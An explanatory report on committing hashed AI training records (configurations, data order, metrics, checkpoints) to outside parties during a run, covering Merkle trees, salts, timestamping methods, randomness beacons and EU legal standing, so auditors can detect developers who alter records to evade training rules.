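# Committing AI training records to outside parties during the run

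## Why training records can be rewritten, and what a commitment does

A developer trains a large AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, in many small steps until the model does well at its tasks. The largest runs use thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. During the run, the developer's machines write files about it, and anyone who later wants to know how the model was trained depends on those files. If a law or treaty limits how developers may train, an inspector will probably arrive after the run is over and ask for records that only the developer has held until then.

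One proposed remedy is for the developer to send short cryptographic fingerprints of its records, called commitments, to an outside party while the run is still going. The commitments reveal nothing about the records, but a record altered afterwards will no longer match its commitment. The outside party, called the recipient, vouches for when each commitment arrived. An auditor later checks the records against the commitments, and one body could be both recipient and auditor.

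### What a run leaves behind

A training record has five parts. The configuration is a text file that sets the size of the model, the kinds of training it goes through, and the number of steps for each. The code is kept in the exact version used for the run. The data order lists which examples went in at which step. Metrics are measurements that the program logs during training, such as the error on each batch of data. Checkpoints are saved copies of the weights and the optimizer state, the running totals that the program needs to resume from that point. A configuration takes up a few kilobytes, while a checkpoint may take up terabytes.

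*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) groups most of this into a "training transcript", T = {M, D, W}. M is the metadata needed to repeat the run (settings, random seed, loss function), D is the ordered batches of data, and W is the series of checkpoints.

A model's final weights generally allow no reliable conclusion about what happened during training, as Berghoff (2020) points out in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a paper from Germany's federal IT security agency. The inspector therefore needs the training records, which are easy to change.

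Researchers mostly log their runs with free tools such as TensorBoard, MLflow and Weights & Biases. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, call this common practice and want conference reviewers to check the logs against the papers. But these tools were built for convenience. Weights & Biases' *How do I update run config, tags, and notes* explains how to edit the configuration of a finished run without rerunning it. The MLflow interface in Databricks' *Update* accepts a new status and end time for an existing run. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.tensorboard.writer*, the function that logs a metric takes an optional "walltime" value, which the caller can supply in place of the real clock time.

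People need to fix mislabeled runs, so none of this is a defect, but it makes the dates inside a log very weak evidence. A developer that owns the disks could edit the files directly anyway. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) describe the problem as one of control, since an experiment's author decides what to log, which runs to share, and whether to modify the logs first.

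### One rule, one edited file

Shavit lists things an auditor could learn from a transcript, including the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Shavit also imagines a rule that a model may not exceed a set score on certain tests if it has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for code generation.

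Suppose a regulator sets a simpler rule of the same kind, capping reinforcement learning that builds autonomous agents (models that operate a computer on their own for long stretches) at 20% of all training steps. A developer trains a model for 100,000 steps and spends 35,000 of them on this type of reinforcement learning. The configuration file has one entry for each phase of training, and the entry for the agent phase is 35,000.

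Months later, the developer hears that an inspection is coming. An engineer opens the file, changes the number of agent training steps from 35,000 to 15,000, and moves the other 20,000 into a phase labeled "dialogue tuning". The total is still 100,000 steps, and the model hasn't changed. But the recorded agent share has fallen from 35% to 15%, well under the cap.

A careful inspector would also ask for the metrics and the data order, and compare them with the other records. The developer would then have to doctor those too, which is tedious, but it has weeks to adjust the files until they agree. Checkpoints are harder to fake, because the inspector could re-run a short piece of training from one and see whether it reaches the next. An easy edit that leaves no trace would appeal to the kind of developer Shavit assumes, a "covert adversary" that will break the rule only if it can still look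 compliant.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a one-line note or a checkpoint of several terabytes. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one digit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 output; a brute-force search would take about 2^128 attempts.

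The commitment adds one ingredient, a random value called a salt:

c = H(salt || record)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. The developer sends c to the recipient and keeps the salt and the record. To open the commitment later, the developer gives both to the auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the recipient's copy of c.

This works because of two properties. The first, binding, means that once the developer has handed over c, it cannot find a different record that also opens it. In the example, the engineer would need a salt that makes the edited configuration hash to the old c, and finding one would amount to breaking the hash function. However, if the salt's length is left open, the developer can pass off the last few characters of the salt as the first few of the record without changing the joined string or its hash. Both sides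 should therefore fix the length beforehand.

Hiding means that nobody can work out the record from c. A bare hash does not hide a short, predictable file. If a competitor got the unsalted hash of the configuration and knew everything in it except the number of agent steps, a laptop could try all 100,001 values from 0 to 100,000 in about a second and find the one that matches. With 256 random bits of salt in front, the competitor would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. Each record needs a fresh salt because opening a record reveals its salt, which would expose any other record that shared it to the same guessing.

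Honest developers can fail the check too. If someone loses the salt, or a program re-saves the file with different line endings, the commitment will not open, and the auditor cannot tell this apart from tampering.

A commitment kept in-house is useless, because an engineer who edits the file can immediately compute a new c. The commitment has to reach the outside recipient before the edit, and the recipient has to be able to prove when it arrived.

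### Many records under one hash

A long run produces thousands of files, and the auditor may want to see only a few. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, handles this by committing to many items with one hash, the Merkle root. With four items it looks like this:

```
L1 = H(salt1 || configuration)
L2 = H(salt2 || data order)
L3 = H(salt3 || metrics)
L4 = H(salt4 || checkpoint)

N12 = H(L1 || L2)
N34 = H(L3 || L4)

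root = H(N12 || N34)
```

The developer sends only the root. If the auditor later asks for the metrics, the developer hands over the metrics file, salt3, and two hashes, L4 and N12. The auditor computes L3 from the file and its salt, hashes L3 together with L4 to get N34, then hashes N12 together with N34. If the result equals the root on file, the metrics were in the tree when the developer made the commitment. This is an inclusion proof. If anyone had changed the metrics since then, L3 would be different, and so would every hash computed from it.

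The proof stays short as the tree grows, because each extra level doubles the number of items but adds one hash to the proof. For about a million items, the developer supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The auditor in this example never sees the configuration, the data order or the checkpoint. Berghoff considers this a main attraction of hash trees for developers with trade secrets, arguing that the hashes higher up the tree reveal nothing about the data. That seems right for a large file of weights even without a salt, but it holds for a short configuration only because of the salt.

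An inclusion proof cannot show that the tree is complete. If the developer left out a fifth item, the root would look just as valid.

### Backfilling, omission and false entries

A training record can mislead in several easily confused ways, and commitments don't affect them all in the same way. Keita and Homan distinguish them in their list of attacks on experimental results, which also applies fairly well to the agent rule.

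Backfilling is writing or altering a record after the events and presenting it as made at the time. The edited configuration file is an example. Keita and Homan call their version "log manipulation" and address it the same way this report does. Once an outside service has signed a hash of the log, any later edit can be detected.

Commitments do not reveal work that the developer omits. The developer could run the extra 20,000 agent steps as a separate job and send nothing about that job to anyone, and every commitment it did send would still open correctly. Keita and Homan address a similar problem, selective reporting, where a researcher runs an experiment many times and shows only the best result. Their software registers every run started under it, including the ones that failed, so that a reader can see how many there were. They acknowledge that it does not show runs started outside it.

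A developer can also commit to a false entry on time. On the first day, the developer writes 15,000 in the configuration file, commits to that file, and launches the run from a different file that contains 35,000. The commitment then binds the developer to a false record. The closest case in Keita and Homan is the fake training loop, a script that prints plausible numbers without doing the training. Hashing can't expose this kind of falsehood, so someone has to compare the record with the computation.

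Commitment is aimed at backfilling, since a developer that decides to cover something up only after the run is too late. It also puts some pressure on a developer that makes false entries during the run, which must decide to cheat early and then keep a false log consistent for months without knowing how the run will turn out. Shavit adds that the developer has to commit without knowing which checks the auditor will apply, and auditors can keep a collection of checks secret, much as nuclear inspectors do not disclose all their methods. This deters cheating but does not stop a determined developer that plans ahead.

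### How the proposal developed

In May 2020, Berghoff considered a different culprit, an attacker who slips crafted examples into the training data to manipulate the resulting model (known as poisoning). The paper's scheme records the whole training procedure in a hash tree. The leaves hold the network's initial set-up and weights, the training algorithm with its settings, a numbered list of the data items with their hashes, and the sequence of item numbers that the run used. Whoever ran the training signs the root. A checker can then repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. Because this takes as much computation as the original run, a second version adds checkpoints so that the checker can repeat only some of the stretches between them.

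Berghoff states that this shows which data went into the model, but not whether the data were clean. A signature ties the root to the signer but doesn't prevent backfilling, because a developer that holds the signing key could build a different tree a year later and sign that one. The paper's scheme has no outside party collecting roots during the run.

Shavit supplied the regular reports and the regulator. The scheme is meant to work between rival governments as well as between a government and its own companies, and it has more machinery than commitments alone:

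- Firmware on each AI chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory now and then, at random moments so that the developer cannot swap in fake ones beforehand, and stores a hash of the copy.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every run. Periodically it reports the chips' hashes along with a hashed version of the matching transcripts: hashes of the metadata, of each checkpoint and of the sequence of training examples.
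- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and choose which parts of the transcripts to test. The developer brings the real files to a computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks them against the reported hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and tells the inspectors only whether they passed.
- Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can train on a secret stockpile.

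Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their settings and data batches before training starts. They then cannot invent a transcript to fit the weights that a chip later happens to save, because those weights do not exist when the developer commits. Shavit notes that this is difficult in online reinforcement learning, where the training data cannot be known ahead of time because the model produces much of it during the run. The agent rule concerns this kind of training. For such a run, the developer would have to keep committing as new data appear, rather than only once at the start.

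Most of that scheme needs new firmware and inspectors, but Shavit writes that responsible companies could voluntarily log and publish hashed transcripts of their large runs without either. This would not prove that they had trained nothing else, but it would show that this kind of logging can be done and might help set an industry standard.

The idea then appeared in policy documents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopted Shavit's transcripts and chip logging, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed audit trails that are difficult to falsify, "possibly using cryptographic techniques", as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do. In June 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, released Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*,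 which sketches rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. One rule would require developers to commit all checkpoints and the training data used between them to at least one independent governing body, without revealing either. Cankaya offers the list of rules as an illustration, and most of the paper is about devices that hash a data center's network traffic.

Working software exists on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype platform that trains a model and records signed hashes of the job's files during training. Keita and Homan's tool wraps an ordinary training command and, when the session closes, sends one 64-character hash to an outside service, which signs it. This timing suits an experiment of a few hours better than a run of several months. One published record covers a model with 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that took 2 hours and 23 minutes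 to train.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that comes closer to committing during the run. A scientist posts a full plan of the run to a shared ledger before training, then posts a Merkle root at the end of each epoch, which is usually one pass through the data. Each root covers that epoch's weights, optimizer state and batch order. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues tested the checking process on models of up to about 500,000 parameters but have not yet implemented the ledger commitments.

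## Proving when a record existed

A hash does not show when it was computed. The engineer's edited configuration file has the same hash whether someone computes it on the first day of the run or a week before the inspection. Anyone can type an earlier date next to the hash, so the recipient has to supply the date.

A timestamp is evidence that a certain string of bits existed by a certain time. It doesn't show how long the bits existed before then, so a file timestamped 3 March could be a year older. A timestamp is still enough to catch backfilling, because a file that an engineer edited after 3 March did not exist in its edited form on that date.

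But a timestamp does not show that the record was the only version. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, gives the example of a dispute over an old online chat, where someone who anticipated what the dispute would be about could have timestamped two conflicting logs. Similarly, an AI developer that plans ahead could timestamp one configuration file with 35,000 agent steps and another with 15,000, then reveal whichever suits it. Only some timestamping methods allow this.

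### A signature from a timestamping authority

The usual method follows RFC 3161, an internet standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The developer sends a hash to a company or public body that acts as the timestamping authority. The authority adds the current time and a serial number, signs all three with a key it uses only for timestamping, and returns the result, called a token. Years later, an auditor checks the signature and compares the hash in the token with the developer's commitment.

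The token gives the time to the second or finer and can include a margin of error. Todd (2017), in *Disposable Key Trusted Timestamping Design*, estimates that a trusted service can credibly be accurate to about a second, which is far more precision than a run of several months needs.

A token's date is reliable only if the authority is honest and its key is secure. An authority that colludes with the developer, or a thief who steals the key, can sign any date, and the false date can't be detected from the token alone. Adams and colleagues warn that once a key is stolen, nobody can trust any token signed with it, although an audit trail of issued tokens may help to separate genuine ones from forgeries. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that anyone faking a date would have to corrupt both.

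The standard forbids the authority from naming the requester in the token, so an auditor can't tell from the tokens how many commitments the developer obtained. This is why the trick with two configuration files works.

### Linking each timestamp to its neighbors

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted a service that could not issue false dates even if it tried. Their solution mixes each customer's request into the next customer's certificate. For the nth request, the service signs

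```
C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n)
L_n = (t_{n-1}, id_{n-1}, y_{n-1}, H(L_{n-1}))
```

where t is the time, id identifies the customer, y is the hash that the customer submitted, and L is the link to the previous certificate. When the next request comes in, the service also tells the customer who made it.

Suppose in September the developer persuades the service to issue a certificate dated March. Other customers already hold the real March certificates, and none of those contains the developer's new hash. A suspicious auditor can ask the customer who supposedly came next for its certificate, look for the hash, and then go on to the customer after that. The only way to cheat is to prepare a false chain of accomplices that is longer than the auditor is willing to follow.

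So the service need not be honest, but some of its customers must be, and they must have kept their certificates. In a variant, the service links each request to the next k customers, and any one of them can then confirm it. Haber and Stornetta also describe a version with no central service, in which the hash determines which k customers must sign the time. If half the customers were corrupt and k were 80, a cheat would have to try about 2^80 hashes to find one that picked only accomplices. This version needs a large pool of customers, so a scheme for a handful of AI developers would have to find them elsewhere.

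Linking shows only that a request arrived after the previous one and before the next. Those two requests may be seconds apart at a busy service, but they would be hours apart at a service that receives one request a day from each of three developers.

Publishing a hash removes the need to call on other customers. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining many requests in a hash tree and printing the root in a newspaper, since libraries everywhere keep copies. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of one of its hashes in the New York Times in 2018. Once the newspaper is published, even the service and the developer together cannot add to that day's tree, though the printed date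 is precise only to the day.

### Anchoring in a public blockchain

A blockchain can replace the newspaper. Bitcoin's blockchain is a public ledger, and the network adds a block of transactions to it about every ten minutes. Participants called miners use computing power to compete to add each block. A block's header contains a time and the Merkle root of the block's transactions.

OpenTimestamps, a free service that Todd announced in 2016, uses this in four steps:

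1. The developer submits a hash to one of the service's public servers.
2. The server combines all the hashes it received in the same second into a Merkle tree and passes on the root.
3. A second server, called a calendar, puts such roots into a Bitcoin transaction, usually within a few hours.
4. The developer downloads the chain of hashes that leads from its own submission up to the block header.

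The auditor recomputes that chain and compares the result with a copy of the blockchain. The server operators can't forge a timestamp because this check doesn't rely on anything they claim. A server could go offline before the developer downloads the proof, so the software uses two calendar servers by default.

To put a September hash into a March block, a cheat would have to redo six months of the network's computation and overtake the honest miners. Miners could more easily write false times in new blocks. Todd judges that a block's time is very likely right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day, even if a sizable minority of miners lie.

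For a stricter bound, Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposed taking the latest time in N consecutive blocks and adding two hours for honest clock errors. This fails only if dishonest miners produced all N blocks. If they control a share q of the computing power, the probability is q^N, so miners with 20% would produce six in a row with probability 0.2^6, or about 0.006%. Tom Harding objected on the same mailing list that dishonest miners could build a rival chain of blocks in the meantime, which would greatly improve their chances. Todd conceded that the formula assumes miners won't waste money on blocks that the network rejects, but replied that an auditor with an up-to-date copy of the blockchain would reject those blocks too. Todd called the situation hopeless if dishonest miners control more than half of the computing power.

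An error of a few hours hardly matters for a training run. The larger drawback is that anyone can submit any number of hashes, so the developer can again timestamp both configuration files.

### A regulator's own log

The simplest method is for the regulator to record each commitment with its sender and arrival time, which is as precise as the regulator's clock. Haber and Stornetta start from a similar arrangement, a "digital safety-deposit box" in which a time-stamping service keeps a copy of the whole document. They object that it lacks privacy, needs too much storage, and does nothing to stop the service from colluding with a client. Hashing solves the privacy and storage problems, but a bribed official could still add a backdated entry.

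A regulator that keeps the log for its own inspections may accept this risk, but a court or a foreign government has less reason to. The developer also needs protection, since a careless regulator could lose a commitment and then accuse the developer of never having sent it. A signed receipt for every commitment would settle that dispute.

Unlike all the other methods, the log shows who sent each commitment and how many they sent. If a developer commits to two configuration files for the same run, the log records both, and the regulator can ask about the second.

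It seems best, then, to keep such a log and use another method to protect it from its keeper. Todd suggests having a trusted service sign the time to the second, then timestamping the signature with Bitcoin. If the regulator anchored a hash of its whole log every evening, a corrupt official would have only until that evening to insert a false line. Append-only public logs, such as those for web certificates, extend this idea.

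### Proving that a record came later

A cheating developer can avoid having to falsify its log during a live run. It could train the model secretly in the spring, edit the records afterwards, and then submit one commitment a day over the summer as if the run were live. Every timestamp would be genuine, because an old record can be given a new timestamp.

To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence that a record did not exist before a certain time. Bayer and colleagues point out that a record can provide this evidence by including something nobody could have predicted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public "randomness beacon" that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value is signed and dated, and is published with the hash of the previous value so that not even NIST can change an old value unnoticed. Nobody could have completed a file containing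 the value for noon on 3 March before that time, unless someone at NIST had fixed or leaked the value in advance. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes two safeguards against that. A beacon can mix in public values from outside to show that its operator did not compute the output beforehand, and users can combine several beacons.

Suppose the developer takes a beacon value b, joins it to the Merkle root r of its records, and sends

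c = H(b || r)

This proves that the developer computed c after b came out, but it doesn't show how old the records under r are. A developer who finished a run in the spring can hash an old root together with this morning's b in a fraction of a second. Typing b into the configuration file doesn't solve this, because every other line of the file can still be old.

Haber and Stornetta noted in 1991 that if time can pass between making a document and stamping it, no method can show that the document is recent. They made an exception for cases where stamping is part of making the record, such as a telephone switch that will not process a call until it has the linking information from the previous one.

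Training can work similarly if the computation depends on b. For example, a rule might require the developer to shuffle each day's training data with a random number generator seeded by the first beacon value after midnight. The order of the data affects every update to the weights, so the developer cannot compute that evening's checkpoint before that value is published. A run from the spring would have used a different order. The auditor derives the required order from the beacon value, then replays a short stretch of training from one committed checkpoint to check whether that order produces the next. Without the replay, the developer could submit its spring checkpoints with a data order it never used.

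If the evening's commitment also gets a timestamp, the day's training must have taken place between midnight and the time on that timestamp.

Seeding the data order doesn't show which weights the developer began with, and those might come from a model it trained earlier. For a run that supposedly starts from scratch, the beacon could also seed the random initial weights. In the agent phase, where the model produces much of its own training data, the seed would have to determine the choice of tasks and the random draws used to generate the model's outputs.

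### Fixing the order of commitments

Timestamps don't always establish which of two commitments came first. Under RFC 3161, if two tokens are each accurate to one second, their order is certain only if their times are more than two seconds apart or the authority promises to keep its tokens in order. Todd notes that with OpenTimestamps, a later submission can occasionally reach the blockchain before an earlier one.

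The developer can fix the order by including the previous commitment in each new one:

c_n = H(c_{n-1} || b_n || r_n)

Here r_n is the Merkle root of the nth batch of records, b_n is a beacon value, and the chain begins with a string of zeros in place of c_0. Nobody can compute c_58 without c_57. Once the recipient has c_58, the developer can't remove c_57, swap it with c_56 or insert anything between them.

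*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves this for a chain of the same design. If two different sequences of equal length end in the same hash, working backwards from the end must lead to a step where different inputs produce the same output, which is a collision in the hash function. The last hash therefore fixes the content and order of everything before it, provided that the auditor also knows the number of commitments.

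Chaining also helps if a timestamp token is lost. If the developer loses its token for c_57, it can still use the token for c_60 to show that c_57 existed by the time c_60 was timestamped.

This order applies only to the commitments, though, so the records under c_58 could still be older than those under c_57. A developer could also build two chains side by side and later show only one. The regulator's log would prevent this if it accepted only one chain per run.

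### Keeping timestamps valid for years

An inspection or a lawsuit may come long after the run, and signed tokens can become less reliable in the meantime as authorities retire their keys and cryptographers find weaknesses. According to Adams and colleagues, if an authority retires a key that nobody has stolen and records the reason, the tokens it has already issued stay valid. If it gives no reason, auditors must treat all of them as invalid. Todd proposes that the service use a separate key for each short period and delete it afterwards, so that a later thief can't use it to backdate tokens. Newspaper and blockchain timestamps don't rely on an authority's key, but like signed tokens they depend on the hash function staying secure.

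A hash function usually weakens in stages. First, researchers learn to make collisions, which are pairs of files with the same hash. This has happened to SHA-1, an older relative of SHA-256. In *SHA1 Is Broken, But It's Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps*, Todd presents two different files that share one valid timestamp. He argues that the timestamp is still true because whoever made the pair had to make both files at once, so both existed by the stated date. Backdating a new file would require a preimage attack, which means finding a file that matches an existing hash. That is much harder than making a collision.

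That argument holds for dates, but it doesn't protect an auditor of training records. A developer that could make collisions might prepare a true and a false configuration file with the same hash on the first day, then send one commitment that matches both. Commitments therefore need a hash function with no known collisions, such as SHA-256.

A developer can keep an aging timestamp useful by renewing it before the old method fails. The developer hashes the record, its salt and the old token together with a newer function, then gets a new timestamp on the result. This preserves the original date because nobody could yet forge the old timestamp when the new one was issued. Haber and Stornetta first proposed renewing the certificate alone. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later, because the certificate contains only the old hash, which no longer identifies a single document once people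 can make collisions.

For a training run, the correction requires the developer to read and hash every checkpoint again, at up to several terabytes each. The developer cannot renew the timestamp of a checkpoint it has deleted.

### Legal standing in the European Union

The date must also be one that a court will accept. Under the European Union's regulation on electronic identification and trust services (eIDAS), courts may not reject a timestamp solely because it is electronic or because it is not "qualified". If a timestamp is qualified, the court presumes that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed, unless the other side shows otherwise.

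To qualify, a timestamp must bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes, use an accurate clock linked to Coordinated Universal Time, and carry the signature or seal of a qualified provider, or an equivalent. National supervisory bodies decide which providers qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists technical standards, and timestamps that meet them are presumed to comply. Among other things, providers must keep signing keys in certified hardware, use approved algorithms, and run a penetration test every year. They must also support RFC 3161 requests over an encrypted web connection, so a developer could get qualified timestamps with the ordinary protocol.

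Two other services under eIDAS suit a regulator's log. With qualified registered delivery, courts presume that the data were sent and received by the parties identified, at the times indicated, so it could serve as the developer's receipt. Courts also presume that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the right chronological order. Only qualified providers may create and manage such a ledger, and Bitcoin's miners are not qualified providers, so a developer relying on OpenTimestamps would have to prove the date by explaining to the court how the system works.

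## What each commitment should cover

A timestamp dates only the files that went into the hash. If the developer in the example had committed its metrics every day but never its configuration file, the engineer could still change 35,000 agent steps to 15,000 after the run, and every commitment would open correctly.

Berghoff says each commitment should cover enough information for someone else to repeat the training exactly. The paper's appendix lists that information, down to the number of neurons in each layer. Berghoff also wants developers to agree on one standard list and one tree structure.

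### Configuration and code

The configuration records the developer's plan for the run, including the model's size, the length of each phase and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Without it, the auditor has no dated figure for the agent share.

But a phase labeled "dialogue tuning" could run agent tasks from the first day, and the auditor would need the code to find out. Developers usually identify code by the ID that the version-control program Git assigns to each saved version of the source files. This ID doesn't cover edits that an engineer made but never saved to Git. The replay checklist in *FSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, therefore pairs the ID with a "dirty flag" that marks such edits. The flag doesn't show what the edits were, though, and Git's IDs have traditionally used SHA-1, a weaker hash function than SHA-256.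 Hashing the source files themselves with SHA-256, along with the exact versions of the software libraries, is safer.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead hash the compiled program that the chips run at each step. This is closer to what happened, but people can't easily read compiled programs, so an auditor would want the source code too.

### Data, order and seeds

A committed list of the training data lets an auditor ask whether a particular document or a banned source went into the model. A list of hashes, as in Berghoff's scheme, fixes the content of each item. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) commits to document IDs instead, which fix the text only if each ID is computed from it. Otherwise the developer could later assign the same ID to a different document.

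The order shows which items the run used at each step. Without it, an auditor might learn that the run included agent tasks but not how many steps they took up, and replay would fail.

Replay also needs the random seeds that determine the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Shavit would also use seeds to catch developers who report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Every run would have to draw its initial weights from a known generator and a short seed. The auditor could then regenerate those weights and compare them with the first checkpoint, and already trained weights wouldn't match. Developers often have good reasons to start from an existing model, so the rule would need an exception for runs whose first commitment names the earlier run.

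### Metrics

Committing metrics takes little extra work because the files are small and developers already keep them. Metrics committed promptly can show what the developer knew and when, such as the date the model first passed a test for a dangerous ability.

A hash of the loss curve (the training error at each step) proves on its own only that the developer had those numbers by the date of the commitment. The fake training loop that Keita and Homan describe could have produced them.

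Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a much richer log would help, with 15 or 16 statistics for every step. Their simulated forger trained for part of a run, then filled in the rest by repeating the statistics from the last genuine epoch with some noise added. Given one forged run and one honest run, none of the three detectors rated the forged one as more suspicious more than 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Replaying ten short segments from checkpoints, by contrast, caught every run in which half the steps were fake and more than half of the runs in which a tenth were. The models were tiny and the forger had only one method, but a cleverer forger would presumably be even harder to detect from statistics.

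Metrics are more useful when the auditor also has checkpoints. For example, the auditor can load the committed weights for step 60,000, compute the error on the batch used at that step, and compare the result with the log.

### Weights and optimizer state

The final weights let an auditor check that the model being sold is the one the recorded run produced. The auditor can also replay training from earlier checkpoints, but only if they include the optimizer state.

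Adam, a common optimizer, shows why. It keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients (the directions in which the error rises), and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, each step computes

```
m = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g
v = 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²
weight = weight − learning rate × m / √v
```

where g is the new gradient. Suppose that m was 0.010 for some weight when the developer saved the checkpoint, and the next gradient is −0.002. In the original run, m becomes 0.0088, so the weight goes down. An auditor without the optimizer state has to start with m at zero, gets −0.0002, and moves the weight up. With the corrections included, Adam's first step after such a reset moves every weight by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. The replay would then miss the next checkpoint even if the developer had been perfectly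 honest.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore commits both averages. Nguyen and colleagues also save the state of the data augmentation, the random flips and crops their program applies to training images.

### Showing the learning rate but not the data mix

The developer would have to reveal everything to open a single hash of all these files, including terabytes of weights and its trade secrets. A Merkle tree lets the developer open only selected parts, and its leaves can be single settings, each with its own salt, rather than whole files.

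Suppose the auditor suspects the developer of padding the run to meet the 20% cap on agent steps. If 35,000 of its 100,000 steps were agent steps, the developer could add 75,000 other steps at a learning rate of almost zero. These would barely change the model, but would lower the agent share to 35,000 out of 175,000, or 20%. The auditor asks for the learning rate in the final phase. The developer is willing to show that, but not its data mix (the shares of web text, code, books and so on).

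If each setting has its own leaf, the configuration's part of the tree looks like this:

```
F1 = H(salt1, "final learning rate", 0.0003)
F2 = H(salt2, "data mix", [shares of each source])
F3 = H(salt3, "agent steps", 35000)
F4 = H(salt4, "batch size", 4096)

F12 = H(F1 || F2)
F34 = H(F3 || F4)
configuration root = H(F12 || F34)
```

The developer gives the auditor salt1, the name and value of the first setting, and an inclusion proof that begins with F2 and F34. The auditor can then confirm the planned learning rate while seeing only a hash of the data mix. To check that the run followed the plan, the auditor would also need the learning rate at each step, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds to its chain of hashes.

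*RFC 9901* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell) specifies a similar method for digital credentials, so that someone can prove a birth date without revealing an address. Each hash covers the item's name as well as its value, and the issuer can add decoy hashes to hide how many items there are.

Each training record should have a fixed layout, with every leaf position assigned to a particular item. If leaves were instead identified by hidden names, a developer could include two called "final learning rate" with different values, then open whichever one suited it. When the first leaf always holds the final learning rate, the path to the root shows the auditor that it received the first leaf. The developer can put a salted "none" in any position it doesn't need, and nobody can tell from the hash that the position is empty.

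Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting a developer prove a statement about a value, such as that the learning rate stayed above some minimum, without revealing the value. Liu and Sharma judge that existing proofs of this kind are usually too slow for training large models.

### Guessing what is under a hash

In this example, the developer gives the auditor F2 itself, so F2 needs its salt. If the data mix divided training among five known sources in whole percentages, there would be 4,598,126 possible mixes. Without the salt, a laptop could hash all of them in seconds and see which one gives F2.

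Ed Felten described the same weakness in hashed Social Security numbers in 2012, on the technology blog of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Commenters pointed out that the word "salt" can mislead, because websites that store hashed passwords usually keep the salt next to the hash. A salt stored this way stops a thief from preparing one table of hashes for every website, but not from guessing a particular password. Felten agreed that the added value must be secret. A developer must likewise keep each salt secret until it opens that item.

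Fett and colleagues require a new random salt for every item and recommend at least 128 bits. A developer with millions of items could compute each salt from one secret key and the item's number, and would then need to protect only the key.

Even hashes of weights can need salts. Developers often round weights to a few bits to save memory, and according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor could confirm a guess about a row of rounded weights by hashing it. Whole files are too large to guess from scratch, but an outsider could hash a public model's files to find out whether the developer had started from that model.

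### Logs for individual training examples

The most detailed data records follow each example through training. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a system called FG-Trac that keeps five logs:

- the hashed ID of the person behind each example
- whether the example was for training, validation or testing
- how much attention the model paid to each type of input, such as brain scans or personal details
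- an estimate of how each training example affected the model's predictions for other examples
- the time, cost and model version of each training event

FG-Trac puts the log entries into a Merkle tree and records the root on a blockchain. People can then request the entries about themselves and check them against the root. For one participant in a brain-scan dataset, the system reported the role of the person's record, the last epoch that used it, and its estimated effect on 58 other participants.

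The logging slowed training by less than 2% for a simple image classifier and produced 1.2 gigabytes of logs for 60,000 images. On two medical datasets, each epoch took about 2.5 and 2.9 times as long, partly because estimating influence took extra time.

FG-Trac doesn't fully protect against backfilling. Chen and colleagues write that it commits periodically, but their published algorithm commits only after the training loop ends, so the operator could edit the logs until then. They also assume that the operator doesn't bypass the logging. FG-Trac also has a privacy weakness, because it hashes personal IDs without a salt. If the IDs were hospital patient numbers, anyone who knew the format could hash every possible number and look for matches.

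Liu and Sharma deliberately include in their record a hash of every short window of text in the training data, so anyone who has a document can test whether the run used it. This is useful for finding test questions or banned material in the data, but a developer that wants to keep its sources secret would object to such tests.

### One format for every file

Harmless changes other than different line endings can also stop a commitment from opening. A program might save a learning rate as 0.0003 one day and 3e-4 another, or list the settings in a different order.

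One solution is a canonical format, which allows only one way to write each value. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON, a common text format for settings. It would write both versions of the learning rate as 0.0003. Fett and colleagues instead hash whatever text the issuer produced and require the holder to present exactly that text later. This works for a configuration file if the developer archives the original and never lets a program re-save it.

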